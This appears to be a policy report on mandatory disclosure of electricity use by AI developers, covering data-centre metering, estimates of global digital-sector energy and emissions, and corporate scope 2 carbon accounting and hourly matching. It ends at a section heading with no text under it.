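# Mandatory disclosure of electricity use by AI developers: lessons from the reporting of digital-sector energy and emissions

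## How AI's electricity use is measured and who holds the figures

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run in data centres, buildings that hold racks of computers and the equipment to power and cool them. Data centres are using more and more electricity, and grid planners, climate researchers and governments want to know how much of it goes to AI. Few companies publish figures that would show this. Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to supply them. The European Union already requires operators of larger data centres to report energy and water figures to an EU database. In *Information Is Power*, a 2026 policy brief, Maksimov urged the US Congress to have the Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, run a compulsory scheme.

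A disclosure law has to name the company that reports. An AI developer is a company that trains AI models, whether or not it owns the data centres it uses. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer users. Both use electricity, often in a data centre that another company owns, so it matters where the meters are and who can read them.

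### From the utility's meter to the model

The electricity utility's meter at the edge of the site records all the electricity that arrives from the grid. The utility normally uses the reading to bill the data-centre operator, the company that runs the building, its power supply and its cooling, so both companies have it. It is probably the most trustworthy figure in the chain, because the buyer and seller have opposite interests and must agree on it. However, it combines the servers' electricity use with that of everything else on the site, including pumps and car-park lights.

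It also misses the electricity that the site generates for itself. Slow grid connections have pushed data-centre developers in the United States towards building their own gas plants. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body whose energy statistics governments use widely, estimated in April 2026 that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas may power data centres by 2030. Only the operator of such a site has the full figure. Backup generators cause a smaller gap of the same kind. Maksimov describes an episode in Virginia in which voltage fluctuations made 60 data centres switch to their own generators. Their demand disappeared from the grid, though the servers presumably kept running.

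After the utility's meter, electricity passes through transformers and uninterruptible power supplies (batteries that bridge an outage), then goes to the computing equipment and to other uses, the largest of which is cooling. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts cooling at about 7 per cent of electricity use in an efficient hyperscale data centre, the very large kind that the biggest technology companies run, and at over 30 per cent in a less efficient enterprise data centre, which a firm runs for its own needs. The operator controls all this equipment and can meter any part of it.

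Operators usually express this division as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The lowest possible value is 1.0. A site that takes in 125 megawatt-hours to deliver 100 to its computers has a PUE of 1.25. Maksimov puts computing equipment's share of a site's demand at 60 to 95 per cent, which corresponds to a PUE between about 1.67 and 1.05. PUE does not show how much electricity a site uses in total, a criticism made in the paper *ICT Sector Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2024).

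The IEA estimates that servers use around 60 per cent of the electricity in a modern data centre on average, storage about 5 per cent and networking up to 5 per cent. This equipment sits in racks, and an operator can meter the circuit that feeds each rack. Where the racks belong to a tenant, the tenant's bill is often based on that reading, so the tenant has it too.

Much of the power in an AI server goes to accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that carry out many calculations at once. Accelerators generally have sensors that measure their own power draw, and whoever controls the server can log the readings. Customers who rent the whole machine can often see the readings too, but those who only send questions to a model over the internet cannot. The sensors don't measure the power used by the rest of the server, the network or the cooling.

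The accelerator is the smallest piece of equipment whose electricity use can be metered. A model is software that may be spread over hundreds of servers, and one server may work for many customers in the same second. A model's electricity use therefore has to be calculated, typically from the hours that accelerators worked on it and the power they drew, with an allowance for overheads. Some of the allowances depend on judgment. For instance, companies keep spare servers switched on so that answers arrive quickly, and someone has to decide which model to count their electricity against.

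Electricity use also depends on the mix of tasks, which the company serving the model is best placed to know. According to the IEA, the energy needed for an AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If every conventional internet search became a simple AI text query, those queries would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use now. Generating video or running a multi-step AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer, so the number of users or queries is a poor guide to consumption.

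### Developer, cloud company and operator

Some companies, such as Google, train models on their own chips in their own data centres, and could in principle trace their electricity use from the substation to an individual answer. Many developers cannot, because they get their electricity through cloud companies or colocation operators. A cloud company owns servers and rents out their use. A colocation operator rents out space, power and cooling to tenants who own the servers.

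Suppose a developer rents accelerators from a cloud company, which has installed them in a colocation building. The building's operator has the utility's bills and the readings for each tenant's circuits. It cannot tell whether the machines on those circuits are training a model or processing hotel bookings, and its contract may well forbid it to look. The cloud company has its servers' power logs and records of which customer used which machine and when, but it depends on the operator for data on cooling. The developer knows what it ran and for how many hours, but it is billed by the machine-hour and may never have seen a figure in kilowatt-hours.

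If only the data-centre operator has to report, the authority gets a reliable total but cannot tell how much of the electricity was used for AI. If only the developer has to report, the authority gets an estimate based on machine-hours and assumptions. If the operator, the developer and the company between them all have to report, the same electricity appears in three returns, and adding them together triples the total. It would probably be more sensible to require each company to pass its reading to the next, with a common identifier for the site, although this would take more legislation and more contracts would have to be rewritten.

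This problem predates AI. *ICT Sector Greenhouse Gas Emissions* draws on ten interviews with people in and around the British video-streaming business, where each organisation looked after its own part of the chain and had to work with the others for the rest. The paper cites an estimate by the Carbon Trust, a climate consultancy, that an hour of streaming in Europe uses 188 watt-hours. The viewer's screen or other device uses 96 of these, the home router 71, the network 20 and data centres 1.

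Figures for the electricity used by an hour of video can differ by a factor of 188 depending on the reporting boundary, the statement of which sites, equipment and activities a figure includes. A figure without one is of little use. Maksimov points out that most of the largest cloud companies publish a single total for the whole organisation, so Amazon's could combine its data centres with its warehouses and grocery stores. An AI developer's boundary also has to specify whether the figure covers rented servers as well as owned ones, cooling as well as chips, and abandoned training runs as well as the one that produced the released model.

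### Power, energy and compute

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity at a given moment, in kilowatts or megawatts (MW). Energy is the amount it uses over a period, in megawatt-hours (MWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so a 100 MW site that runs all year at full load uses

100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876,000 MWh.

A 100 MW data centre running at 80 per cent load uses about 701,000 MWh a year, 175,000 MWh less than at full load. That difference is what a 20 MW data centre would use running at full load all year. A 20 MW site is sizeable, as the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* gives 10 to 25 MW as the range for a conventional data centre.

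The label "100 MW site" is also ambiguous. It may refer to the grid connection or to the installed IT power, which is the most power the computing equipment is rated to draw. If the computers alone can draw 100 MW and the PUE is 1.25, the whole site draws 125 MW at full load and uses 1,095,000 MWh in a year. The same label can cover annual figures that differ by more than half. Household comparisons hide this ambiguity. Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* repeats the IEA's statement that an AI-focused site of 100 MW or more uses as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. At full load, 100 MW comes to 8.76 MWh per household, but readers have to guess both the load and which households the IEA meant.

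Utilities mostly receive figures for power, not energy. Maksimov explains that operators state their expected peak demand when they apply for a grid connection, because the utility has to build for that peak. Peak demand is a poor basis for estimating energy use because, as the IEA notes, operators fill their data centres with servers gradually and often ask for a larger connection than they need at the start. Annual energy figures don't show how demand varies over time, and two sites with the same annual consumption can differ greatly in how difficult they are for a grid operator to manage. Training makes demand jump and drop within a second as the machines alternate between calculating and saving their progress, and the IEA reports repeated swings of more than half of rated capacity in AI data centres. Inference draws steadier power that rises and falls with users' daily activity.

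AI policy has its own measure, compute, which is the amount of calculation performed. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Compute is a total, like energy, and a developer can work it out from its own records without help from the data centre operator. Converting it to electricity requires knowing how many operations the hardware performed per unit of energy in practice, and how much extra energy the building used. A newer chip that does twice the work per kilowatt-hour halves the electricity for the same compute. A rule that requires developers to report only FLOP therefore reveals the size of the computation but not its electricity use.

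### What the world totals rest on

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh each) of electricity in 2025, up 17 per cent in a year. That is an average draw of about 55 gigawatts. It is also about 1.7 per cent of world consumption, which was 28,600 TWh according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. In April 2026 the agency's central projection for 2030 was 950 TWh. In November it gave roughly 1,000 TWh under its Stated Policies Scenario, as reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

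AI's share is harder to pin down. The IEA says that consumption in AI-focused data centres, those full of accelerators, rose by 50 per cent in 2025 and will triple by 2030. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides, adds that conventional data centres will grow by 40 per cent over the same five years. Those growth rates and the two totals are enough to work out the split. If AI-focused centres used A terawatt-hours in 2025, then

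3A + 1.4 × (485 − A) = 950,

and A comes to about 170 TWh. The growth rates are rounded, so anything from 140 to 190 would fit, or roughly a third of the total. Even that is the share of a type of building. Some AI runs in conventional data centres, and some accelerators do other work.

The data-centre totals are modelled estimates, not sums of meter readings. The IEA's main input is the number of servers that manufacturers ship and expect to ship. A model of this kind multiplies the servers in use by an assumed power draw and workload, then adds an assumed overhead for cooling. The world electricity total of 28,600 TWh is more reliable, because power companies meter much of what they generate and deliver. The 1.7 per cent share is thus a modelled number divided by a largely metered one. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) gives an estimate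 of 447 TWh for 2025. This is 38 TWh below the IEA's figure, a gap equal to the annual use of 43 sites of 100 MW running at full power. The modellers may define a data centre differently, but too little data is reported to tell. The IEA calls current consumption substantially uncertain and wants technology companies to disclose more, and more systematically.

### Two tests for a reporting rule

More disclosure helps only if the rule behind it is a good one, and a rule can go wrong in two ways.

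A requirement is enforceable if an outsider can tell whether it was met. The outsider might be an inspector with a legal right to see bills, or a researcher who has only a published table. If a company must report the electricity that passed through its utility's meter last year, its figure can be checked against the utility's records. It is much harder to check whether a company took "reasonable steps to limit energy use", since almost any company can claim to have done so.

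A disclosure requirement is informative if the reported figure changes what a reader would believe or decide. A grid planner who learns that a site has never drawn more than 60 of the 100 MW it reserved may be able to offer some of the remainder to another customer. A company-wide total that includes warehouses would not help the planner, however carefully it was audited. Planners and researchers would find a split between training and inference useful, but no meter separates the two, and an outsider without access to the cloud company's job records would have to rely on the developer's own account.

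## Why estimates of the digital sector's emissions rest on missing data

Researchers were trying to measure the climate impact of digital technology long before AI developers became large users of electricity, and they too were held back by a shortage of company data. They usually study information and communication technology (ICT) as a whole, including data centres, the networks that carry data, and devices such as laptops and phones. Where companies publish too little, analysts fill the gaps with old figures or with confidential ones that nobody else can check.

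### How large the sector's emissions are

*The real climate and transformative impact of ICT* (Freitag and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the main peer-reviewed estimates of the digital sector's emissions, which came from three research groups. For 2020 these ranged from 0.8 to 2.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), a unit that converts every greenhouse gas into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. The estimates differed partly because one group left out televisions. When Freitag and colleagues adjusted all the studies to include televisions and other consumer electronics, the range narrowed to 1.0 to 1.7 billion tonnes, or 1.8 to 2.8 per cent of world emissions.

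Freitag and colleagues then corrected for emissions that all three groups had missed. The groups used life-cycle assessment, which adds up the emissions from making, using and disposing of a product. An analyst can trace a server back to the chip factory and perhaps to the mine, but has to stop somewhere, and any emissions further back are counted as zero. Freitag and colleagues estimated these missing emissions with an economic model of what industries buy from one another and how much each emits. This raised the range to between 1.2 and 2.2 billion tonnes, or 2.1 to 3.9 per cent of the world total. At the top end, the correction adds 500 million tonnes, about four times what one of the groups attributed to all the world's data centres.

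Estimates of data centres' emissions depend heavily on access to company data. Belkhir and Elmeligi used only published sources, some dating from 2008, and projected 495 million tonnes of CO2e for 2020. Belkhir later told the reviewers that this was too high. Malmodin, who had measurements from industry, put the figure at 127 million. A separate estimate that the world's data centres used 205 TWh in 2018 supports the lower figure. At the 0.63 kg of CO2e per kilowatt-hour that Freitag and colleagues assumed for the world's electricity, that comes to 129 million tonnes.

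However, outsiders cannot fully check Malmodin's work because companies supplied part of the data under confidentiality agreements. Malmodin works for Ericsson, which makes network equipment, and a co-author, Lundén, works for the telecoms operator Telia. Andrae and Edler, the remaining group, worked for Huawei but published their sources and calculations, some of which used data from 2011. Without accusing anyone of bias, Freitag and colleagues complained that none of the estimates was both recent and open to inspection.

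Old estimates also stay in use for years. A 2026 review, *The environmental impact of ICT*, still gives the sector's share as 2.1 to 3.9 per cent, although that range describes 2020, before the AI boom.

### Two newer totals

*Measuring the Emissions & Energy Footprint of the ICT Sector* (2024), by the World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, is a newer count built largely from company reports. It puts the sector's 2022 emissions at 567 million tonnes and its electricity use at 1,183 TWh, including the electricity used to make and run devices. Data centres account for 194 TWh of this. This figure leaves out data centres that banks, shops and public bodies run for themselves, so it is not comparable with the IEA's totals.

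Even the 194 TWh is only partly a sum of reported figures. For colocation, the World Bank and ITU started with eight large companies that together used about 30 TWh and had about a third of the market's revenue. They scaled this up to about 110 TWh by assuming that the other operators use as much electricity per dollar of revenue. They scaled up the figure for the three biggest cloud companies in the same way, from 36 to 53 TWh. They used Amazon's British operations, where the law requires disclosure, to estimate the cloud's share of its company-wide total. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, published no climate data.

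Roughly half of the 194 TWh comes from company figures, some of which are themselves estimates. The share was similar in a later study by Malmodin and colleagues. According to Ericsson's summary of that study, *ICT used about 4% of the global electricity in the use stage* (2025), measured and reported data covered about 55 per cent of data-centre electricity in 2020 and about 35 per cent of supply-chain emissions.

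All of these sources give a figure for 2020, but their percentages are misleading unless the reader knows what each is a percentage of.

| Estimate for 2020 | Million tonnes CO2e | Published share of world emissions | World total this implies | Televisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues, common scope | 1,000–1,700 | 1.8–2.8% | 55–61 billion tonnes | included |
| Freitag and colleagues, with supply-chain correction | 1,200–2,200 | 2.1–3.9% | about 57 billion tonnes | included |
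| Ericsson | 764 | 1.4% | about 55 billion tonnes | left out |
| World Bank and ITU | 568 | 1.8% | about 32 billion tonnes | left out |

The World Bank and ITU estimate lower emissions for the digital sector than Ericsson does, but a larger share of the world total, because they divide by emissions from energy alone, while Ericsson divides by all greenhouse gas emissions, including those from land use. If the World Bank and ITU used Ericsson's world total, their share would be about 1.0 per cent. Estimates for a single year therefore range from 1.0 to 3.9 per cent. Better data from companies would narrow only part of that gap, because the rest comes from analysts' choices about what to count.

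### The same electricity in different countries

The choice of country can affect an estimate more than any of this. The Carbon Trust's estimate of 188 watt-hours for an hour of streamed video corresponds to 56 grams of CO2e on the average European grid. *ICT Sector Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, by researchers at Lancaster University, compares this with the Carbon Trust's national figures of 3 grams in Sweden and 76 grams in Germany. Even for the same film on the same screen, the figures differ because power stations emit about 16 grams per kilowatt-hour in the Swedish figure and about 404 in the German one.

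This is a good reason to ask companies to report their electricity use as well as their emissions. A company that reports a million tonnes of emissions from its electricity may have used 2.5 TWh on a grid like Germany's or about 60 TWh on one like Sweden's, and readers cannot tell which. If the company calculates its emissions from the certificates it bought, the figure is an even weaker guide to its consumption.

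The Lancaster researchers recommended that companies report energy use and emissions in a standard form, by country and separately from the "green credentials" they routinely advertise. They wanted industry experts and policymakers to agree on the exact format. Reporting by country would let researchers apply the right carbon intensity to the electricity used in each country. It seems a modest demand, as companies already receive electricity bills from suppliers in particular countries.

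The evidence for what stops companies from reporting is thinner. The Lancaster team's ten interviews covered only seven organisations and did not include requests for energy or emissions data, so they can show what people in the business regard as obstacles, but not how much data is missing. Interviewees said they had no standard method and found it hard to get data from suppliers. They also said that responsibility for emissions along the chain was not clearly defined, and that the available data was often at the wrong level of detail. One telecoms manager also mentioned competition, saying that not knowing whether other companies planned to move to higher-resolution video made it harder to plan carbon cuts.

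### Four causes of a missing figure

The kind of law needed depends on why a company does not publish its electricity use. The company may not know the figure, may have no standard for calculating it, may not be required to publish it, or may prefer to keep it private.

An AI developer that rents servers may not know how much electricity those servers use, and a penalty would only encourage it to guess. For *Carbon Accounting in the Digital Industry* (2024), Samuel, Lucivero and colleagues interviewed 24 researchers, industry staff and policy specialists. One, who worked on standards, said they could give good numbers for four or five categories of supply-chain emissions but would be making up the numbers for another ten, if intelligently. Companies should therefore have a duty to pass meter readings along the supply chain. This duty is most needed in colocation, which also leaves gaps in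 the EU's data. For devices in people's homes, there may be no company that has the data. *Power Assumptions Matter* (2025) notes that sector studies usually take laptop and phone use from averages in earlier research, because they do not collect data on how long people run these devices.

Other companies know their consumption but calculate what they report in different ways. The World Bank and ITU found that some colocation operators count all the electricity in the building as their own, while others assign part of it to their tenants. A standards specialist in Samuel and colleagues' study described a case in which the utility, the data-centre operator and a supplier each counted the same CO2. A fixed reporting boundary would remedy this, and fines are of little use until there is one. The ITU has published a standard for measuring the energy use and emissions of ICT organisations and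 another for the sector as a whole, but no rule requires everyone to use the same one.

Some companies could report without much trouble, but no law requires them to. Nearly all large listed ICT companies publish climate data, according to the World Bank and ITU, sometimes because financial regulators require it. Unlisted companies rarely do. When the Singapore operator M1 moved its mobile network into a separate private company in 2022, M1's reported electricity use fell from about 66,000 to 34,000 MWh because the network's new owner did not publish a separate figure. A rule that applies above a certain level of consumption, whether or not the company is listed, would close this gap.

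A duty to disclose may need new legislation. France's telecoms regulator could demand environmental data from network operators, but it could not demand the same from data centres and equipment makers until parliament passed a law in December 2021. A duty imposed by one country can also help well beyond it. For example, one world estimate used Amazon's British figures.

Companies' reluctance to disclose is the hardest cause of missing data to deal with. An interviewee at a large digital company told Samuel and colleagues that suppliers often shared emissions data only under contracts that forbade its publication. Many telecoms operators also refuse to disclose how much data their networks carry, which researchers need to calculate efficiency, because they consider it commercially sensitive. A law aimed at reluctant companies has to override such contracts, penalise failure to report and provide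 a way to check what companies report, since those that would rather not disclose may be tempted to mislead. It may also have to offer confidentiality. The suppliers described in the interview did allow their figures to be included in a combined total, so some companies might accept reporting to a regulator that published only totals.

When a company does not publish data, outsiders often cannot tell whether it is reluctant to do so or merely not obliged to. *Greening Digital Companies 2026*, by the non-profit World Benchmarking Alliance and the ITU, covers 200 companies and uses only data that they have made public. Of these companies, 163 reported using 494 TWh in 2024, according to the news site IT-Online. A year earlier, 164 companies had reported 581 TWh, by the World Benchmarking Alliance's count. Reported electricity use thus fell by 15 per cent, while reported emissions from the companies'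 own operations and purchased energy rose by 1.2 per cent.

The Standard's *AI boom is testing tech firms climate pledges* (2026) mentions that Amazon gave no electricity figure for 2024, which is one likely reason for the 87 TWh drop. The World Bank and ITU's data imply that Amazon used roughly 35 TWh in 2022, so the missing figure probably explains a good part of the drop, but not all. A reader who took the two totals at face value would conclude that the industry cut its electricity use during an AI building boom.

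### The case against waiting for more data

Samuel and colleagues describe a circle in which poor data prevents agreement on methods, the lack of agreed methods prevents a common standard, and the lack of a standard keeps the data poor. They do not think the usual response, asking for more data, is the answer, because it may reveal new uncertainties and start the circle again while emissions continue. They also warn of "fake precisionism", in which an exact-looking number hides the judgments behind it, and point out that people tend to forget what a standard leaves out. They would rather policymakers learned to decide under uncertainty, with a simple method that uses the data available now and can change later.

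Governments can act before they have good figures, which is a serious objection to any plan that postpones action until then. Ireland acted on one rough but relevant number, without a full carbon account of its data centres. Official statistics showed that their share of the country's electricity had risen from 5 per cent in 2015 to 18 per cent in 2022. The government responded with a list of the kinds of new data centre it would prefer, including those that make efficient use of the grid.

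But the Irish case also shows that a figure for a data centre's annual electricity consumption must exist, because the utility has already metered it. Samuel and colleagues' argument is weaker for this figure and strongest for supply-chain emissions, where an analyst must trace hundreds of materials and decide where to stop. Some of their interviewees were certain of their suppliers' figures, but a contract stopped them from publishing them.

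They want any standard to state its assumptions, name what it excludes and allow for revision, and this advice would suit a disclosure law fairly well. A law could start with metered electricity, which companies can report now, and add a developer's estimated share of a rented data centre once there is a workable method. It could also require each return to list what the total leaves out, so that readers do not mistake it for a complete figure.

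## Company climate reports and voluntary pledges

The largest technology companies publish annual climate reports, mostly voluntarily. These reports are the main public source on the companies' electricity use, but they give more prominence to tonnes of carbon dioxide than to megawatt-hours. Companies can convert electricity use into emissions by either of two accepted methods, and the results can differ by millions of tonnes.

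### From megawatt-hours to tonnes

Most companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, accounting rules overseen by two non-profits, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. The protocol sorts a company's emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers emissions from fuel the company burns itself, for instance in backup generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, heat and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its supply chain and among its customers, such as those from chip factories and business flights.

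For scope 2, the Protocol's 2015 guidance requires a location-based figure and, where a company has contracts for particular sources of power, a market-based one as well. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes the location-based method as using the average emissions of the grids where a company operates, and the market-based method as following its purchasing decisions. As formulas:

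Location-based emissions = electricity used on each grid × that grid's average carbon intensity, added up over all grids.

Market-based emissions = (contracted electricity × carbon intensity of the contracted source) + (remaining electricity × residual carbon intensity).

For wind or solar power, the contracted intensity is zero. The residual intensity is the average for the electricity left on the grid after subtracting the power other customers have claimed. Without that subtraction, the same wind farm would count twice, once for its buyer and again in everyone else's average. Alphabet, Google's parent company, can find comprehensive residual figures only for Europe, and it acknowledges in the notes attached to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on its 2025 data that double counting may occur elsewhere.

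Suppose a data centre uses 500 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in a year on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. Its location-based emissions are

500,000,000 kWh × 400 g = 200,000 tonnes.

The operator now buys certificates for 500 GWh of wind power, and its market-based emissions fall to zero. Its servers use as much electricity as before, and the power stations on that grid burn as much fuel. If it bought certificates for only 300 GWh, the other 200 GWh would count as 80,000 tonnes at the grid average, or 100,000 tonnes at a residual intensity of 500 grams per kWh.

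An energy certificate, called a guarantee of origin in the EU, records that one megawatt-hour came from a given source. A generator can sell it separately from the electricity, as an "unbundled" certificate. A company can instead sign a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract with a particular generator that can help a new wind or solar farm get built. The Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* explains that these agreements also rely on certificates, but the certificates usually come with the power. Buying an unbundled certificate from an old dam probably changes very little, yet it enters the formula at zero, just as a purchase agreement does. Guarantees of origin, rather than purchase agreements, backed about 70 per cent of the renewable electricity that operators claimed in the EU database.

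### How far apart the two figures are

Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) gives six years of emissions figures under both the market-based and location-based methods. Between 2020 and 2024, the company's market-based scope 2 emissions fell from 456,119 to 259,090 tonnes, while its location-based emissions rose from 4.3 million to almost 10 million. *Not greenwashing, but still…* (Le Goff, 2025) gives the market-based fall as 56 per cent, but the fall in these figures is 43 per cent. Google's location-based emissions nearly doubled over the same period, while its market-based emissions roughly tripled.

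| | Electricity (TWh) | Location-based (million tonnes) | Market-based (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 2020 | 10.8 | 4.33 | 0.46 |
| Microsoft 2024 | 29.8 | 9.96 | 0.26 |
| Microsoft 2025 | 37.0 | 12.03 | 2.71 |
| Google 2020 | 15.2 | 5.87 | 0.97 |
| Google 2024 | 32.2 | 11.28 | 3.06 |
| Google 2025 | 43.6 | 15.15 | 2.82 |

Microsoft's reporting years end in June and Google's in December. Google's electricity figure for 2025 comes from New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026).

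In 2025 Microsoft's electricity use rose by 24 per cent and its location-based emissions by 21 per cent, but its market-based emissions rose more than tenfold. The main reason is that in February 2025 Microsoft stopped buying unbundled certificates on short contracts from existing projects, so that it could spend the money on long-term contracts, and it left those certificates out of its accounts for the whole year. S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026) argues that this change could do more for the grid in the long run, even though it raises reported market-based emissions. A reader who followed only the market-based figure would have concluded that Microsoft was getting cleaner until 2024 and then became much dirtier in 2025, but the location-based figure rose steadily throughout.

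Microsoft also reports that 100 per cent of its electricity in 2025 was "direct renewable". This percentage is compatible with 2.7 million tonnes of market-based emissions because it includes the renewable power that any customer of the local grid receives. Contracts and on-site generation covered 34.5 TWh, or 93 per cent, leaving 2.5 TWh. The regional figures imply a larger gap. Three-quarters of the emissions were in Asia, and at the average intensity of Microsoft's Asian grids, about 570 grams per kWh, they correspond to some 3.6 TWh. Microsoft probably contracted for more power in North America than it used there, where it reports 1,232 tonnes of emissions for 20.9 TWh. The surplus counts towards the worldwide total but cannot reduce emissions in Asia.

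Google matched all its electricity use with renewable purchases over the year but still reported 2.8 million tonnes of market-based emissions. Two-thirds of these were in the Asia-Pacific region, which accounts for only 15 per cent of its location-based emissions. Clean power seems to be harder to buy there. According to Eco-Business' *Chinese and US tech firms drive bulk of digital power use*, digital companies in East Asia and the Pacific got 18.5 per cent of their electricity from renewables, compared with 68 per cent in North America.

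Another reason Google's reported scope 2 emissions fell in 2025 is that the company changed its reporting boundary. For that year it counted emissions from cooling and other overheads in the colocation buildings where it rents space, 555,000 tonnes, under scope 3. Including them in scope 2 would have raised its market-based total to about 3.4 million tonnes, more than the figure it published for 2024. Google seems to have revised the 2024 figure to match. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* (2026) gives the fall in scopes 1 and 2 together as 2 per cent, which is too small to fit the 2024 figures as first published. The change is legitimate, and Alphabet explains it in a footnote, but anyone who compares the two years' reports without reading the footnote will get the trend wrong.

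### What the companies leave out

Microsoft and Google both publish a worldwide electricity total. Amazon gave no total for 2024 but said it had matched its energy use with clean power. It repeated the claim for 2025, although its emissions rose, in the report that Holder (2026) describes in *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power*. A claim of 100 per cent matching does not show how much electricity the company used.

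Figures for individual places are rarer. Meta has for some years published electricity use for each of its own data-centre sites. Microsoft's 2026 fact sheet has a table by location that the 2025 edition lacked. Grid planners could use this table, and it is probably the most useful new disclosure in any of these reports. It shows, for example, that Microsoft's site at Boydton, Virginia, used 3.1 TWh, an average draw of 355 megawatts, and that its Dublin sites used 1.3 TWh.

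But the table covers only data centres that Microsoft owns. Its entries add up to 15.9 TWh, or 43 per cent of the company's electricity. Most of the other 21 TWh presumably went to leased data centres, and the rest to offices and laboratories. The table lists 0.8 TWh for Ashburn, which is in the world's densest cluster of data centres, but outsiders cannot tell how much more Microsoft uses in rented buildings nearby. S&P Global notes that leasing is a growing part of Microsoft's strategy, so the share that the table covers may shrink. Deloitte reviewed the company's main figures but not this table.

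Neither Microsoft's fact sheet nor the Alphabet figures that Ernst & Young reviewed separate AI from other computing. The Alphabet figures include emissions for four world regions but no electricity use by country or site. The front page of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) highlights six numbers, including 58 million tonnes of emissions that Google says it avoided and two billion people covered by its flood forecasts. The six do not include electricity use or total emissions.

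Certificates also reduce the supply-chain figures. NewClimate Institute (2026), a German research organisation, found that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft all apply market-based accounting to scope 3, although the current Protocol requires location-based figures, and called this "common malpractice". Microsoft, for instance, publishes two figures for emissions from customers' use of its products in 2025: 1.85 million tonnes, and 0.83 million after subtracting renewable electricity under its own criteria.

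The AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not appear to publish company-wide figures for electricity use. The cloud companies whose servers they rent include some of this use in their own totals, but readers cannot separate it out. This is the worst gap in voluntary reporting, because a disclosure law for AI would be meant to reveal AI developers' electricity use.

### The dispute over hourly matching

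The Protocol's managers began revising the scope 2 rules in 2022. Under the current rules, a company can use solar certificates from June to cover electricity it used on a December night. In October 2025 the managers opened a consultation on a proposal that would require large organisations to match certificates to their consumption hour by hour, and to claim only power that could plausibly have reached them. Smaller organisations would be exempt, and existing long-term contracts would get special treatment.

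The change would matter a good deal to a data centre. The 500 GWh site in the example draws about 57 megawatts day and night. If its certificates came from solar farms whose output overlapped with only 40 per cent of its use, 300 GWh would not be covered. At the grid average, its market-based emissions would be 120,000 tonnes instead of zero. Where no residual figure exists, the proposal would also replace the grid average with the intensity of fossil-fuelled power. At 700 grams per kWh, the market-based figure would be 210,000 tonnes, higher than the location-based one.

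Supporters of stricter rules think that certificates pay for new clean power only if they must match the place and time of the buyer's electricity use. ECOS (2026), an environmental group that works on standards, joined other organisations in a letter backing both requirements. They argued that the old rules let a powerful few shift costs onto other electricity customers, and pointed to growing demand from the largest technology companies. Trellis, a news site on corporate sustainability, reported that Google has used hourly certificates since 2025. Google's *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how the company is expanding their use.

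*Tech giants clash over how to measure their carbon footprint* (McDonnell, 2025) reports that Amazon and Meta oppose Google on hourly matching. Opponents say that hourly matching is expensive to administer and audit, and that it will lead companies to buy less clean energy. In Insurance Journal's *Apple, Amazon Push Back on Stricter Emissions Reporting Rules* (2026), a manager at the clothing company Patagonia predicted a "chilling effect on investment in renewable energy". Some also object on principle that the market-based method records what a company buys, so it need not follow the physical flow of electricity.

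Some respondents to the consultation wanted to restrict claims to newer projects, a third position that seems stronger than the other two. An old hydroelectric dam produces certificates at every hour of the day, so a company that buys them can match its consumption perfectly without adding any generation to the grid. The proposal did not include this restriction.

The consultation on the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Only 22 per cent of respondents, and 12 per cent of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching, according to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62 per cent of the responses, so the results largely reflect the views of those who would have to do the work. Non-profits and academics were split about evenly.

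In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board considered a compromise with two market-based metrics, each allowing different claims. One would require strict matching by time and place, and the other would keep annual matching. A supermajority supported the compromise in an informal poll, but GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026) records no formal decision. The board left open whether companies would have to report both metrics and sent the proposal back to a working group that was to meet in September. The Protocol had originally planned to have revised text by mid-2026. Argus Media, in *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026), expected a second consultation later in 2026 and a final standard in 2027, while Trellis expected a draft of the Protocol's unified corporate standard in the second quarter of 2027. The 2015 guidance applies until the revised standard is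 final.

The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, has moved faster. It made hourly matching optional for now, but *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that it will require large electricity users to disclose how closely they match. Requiring disclosure first is sensible. To calculate the match, a company needs its consumption by hour and by grid, which planners would find far more useful than tonnes of emissions. However, the rule covers only companies that choose to have their targets checked.

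### What a pledge commits a company to

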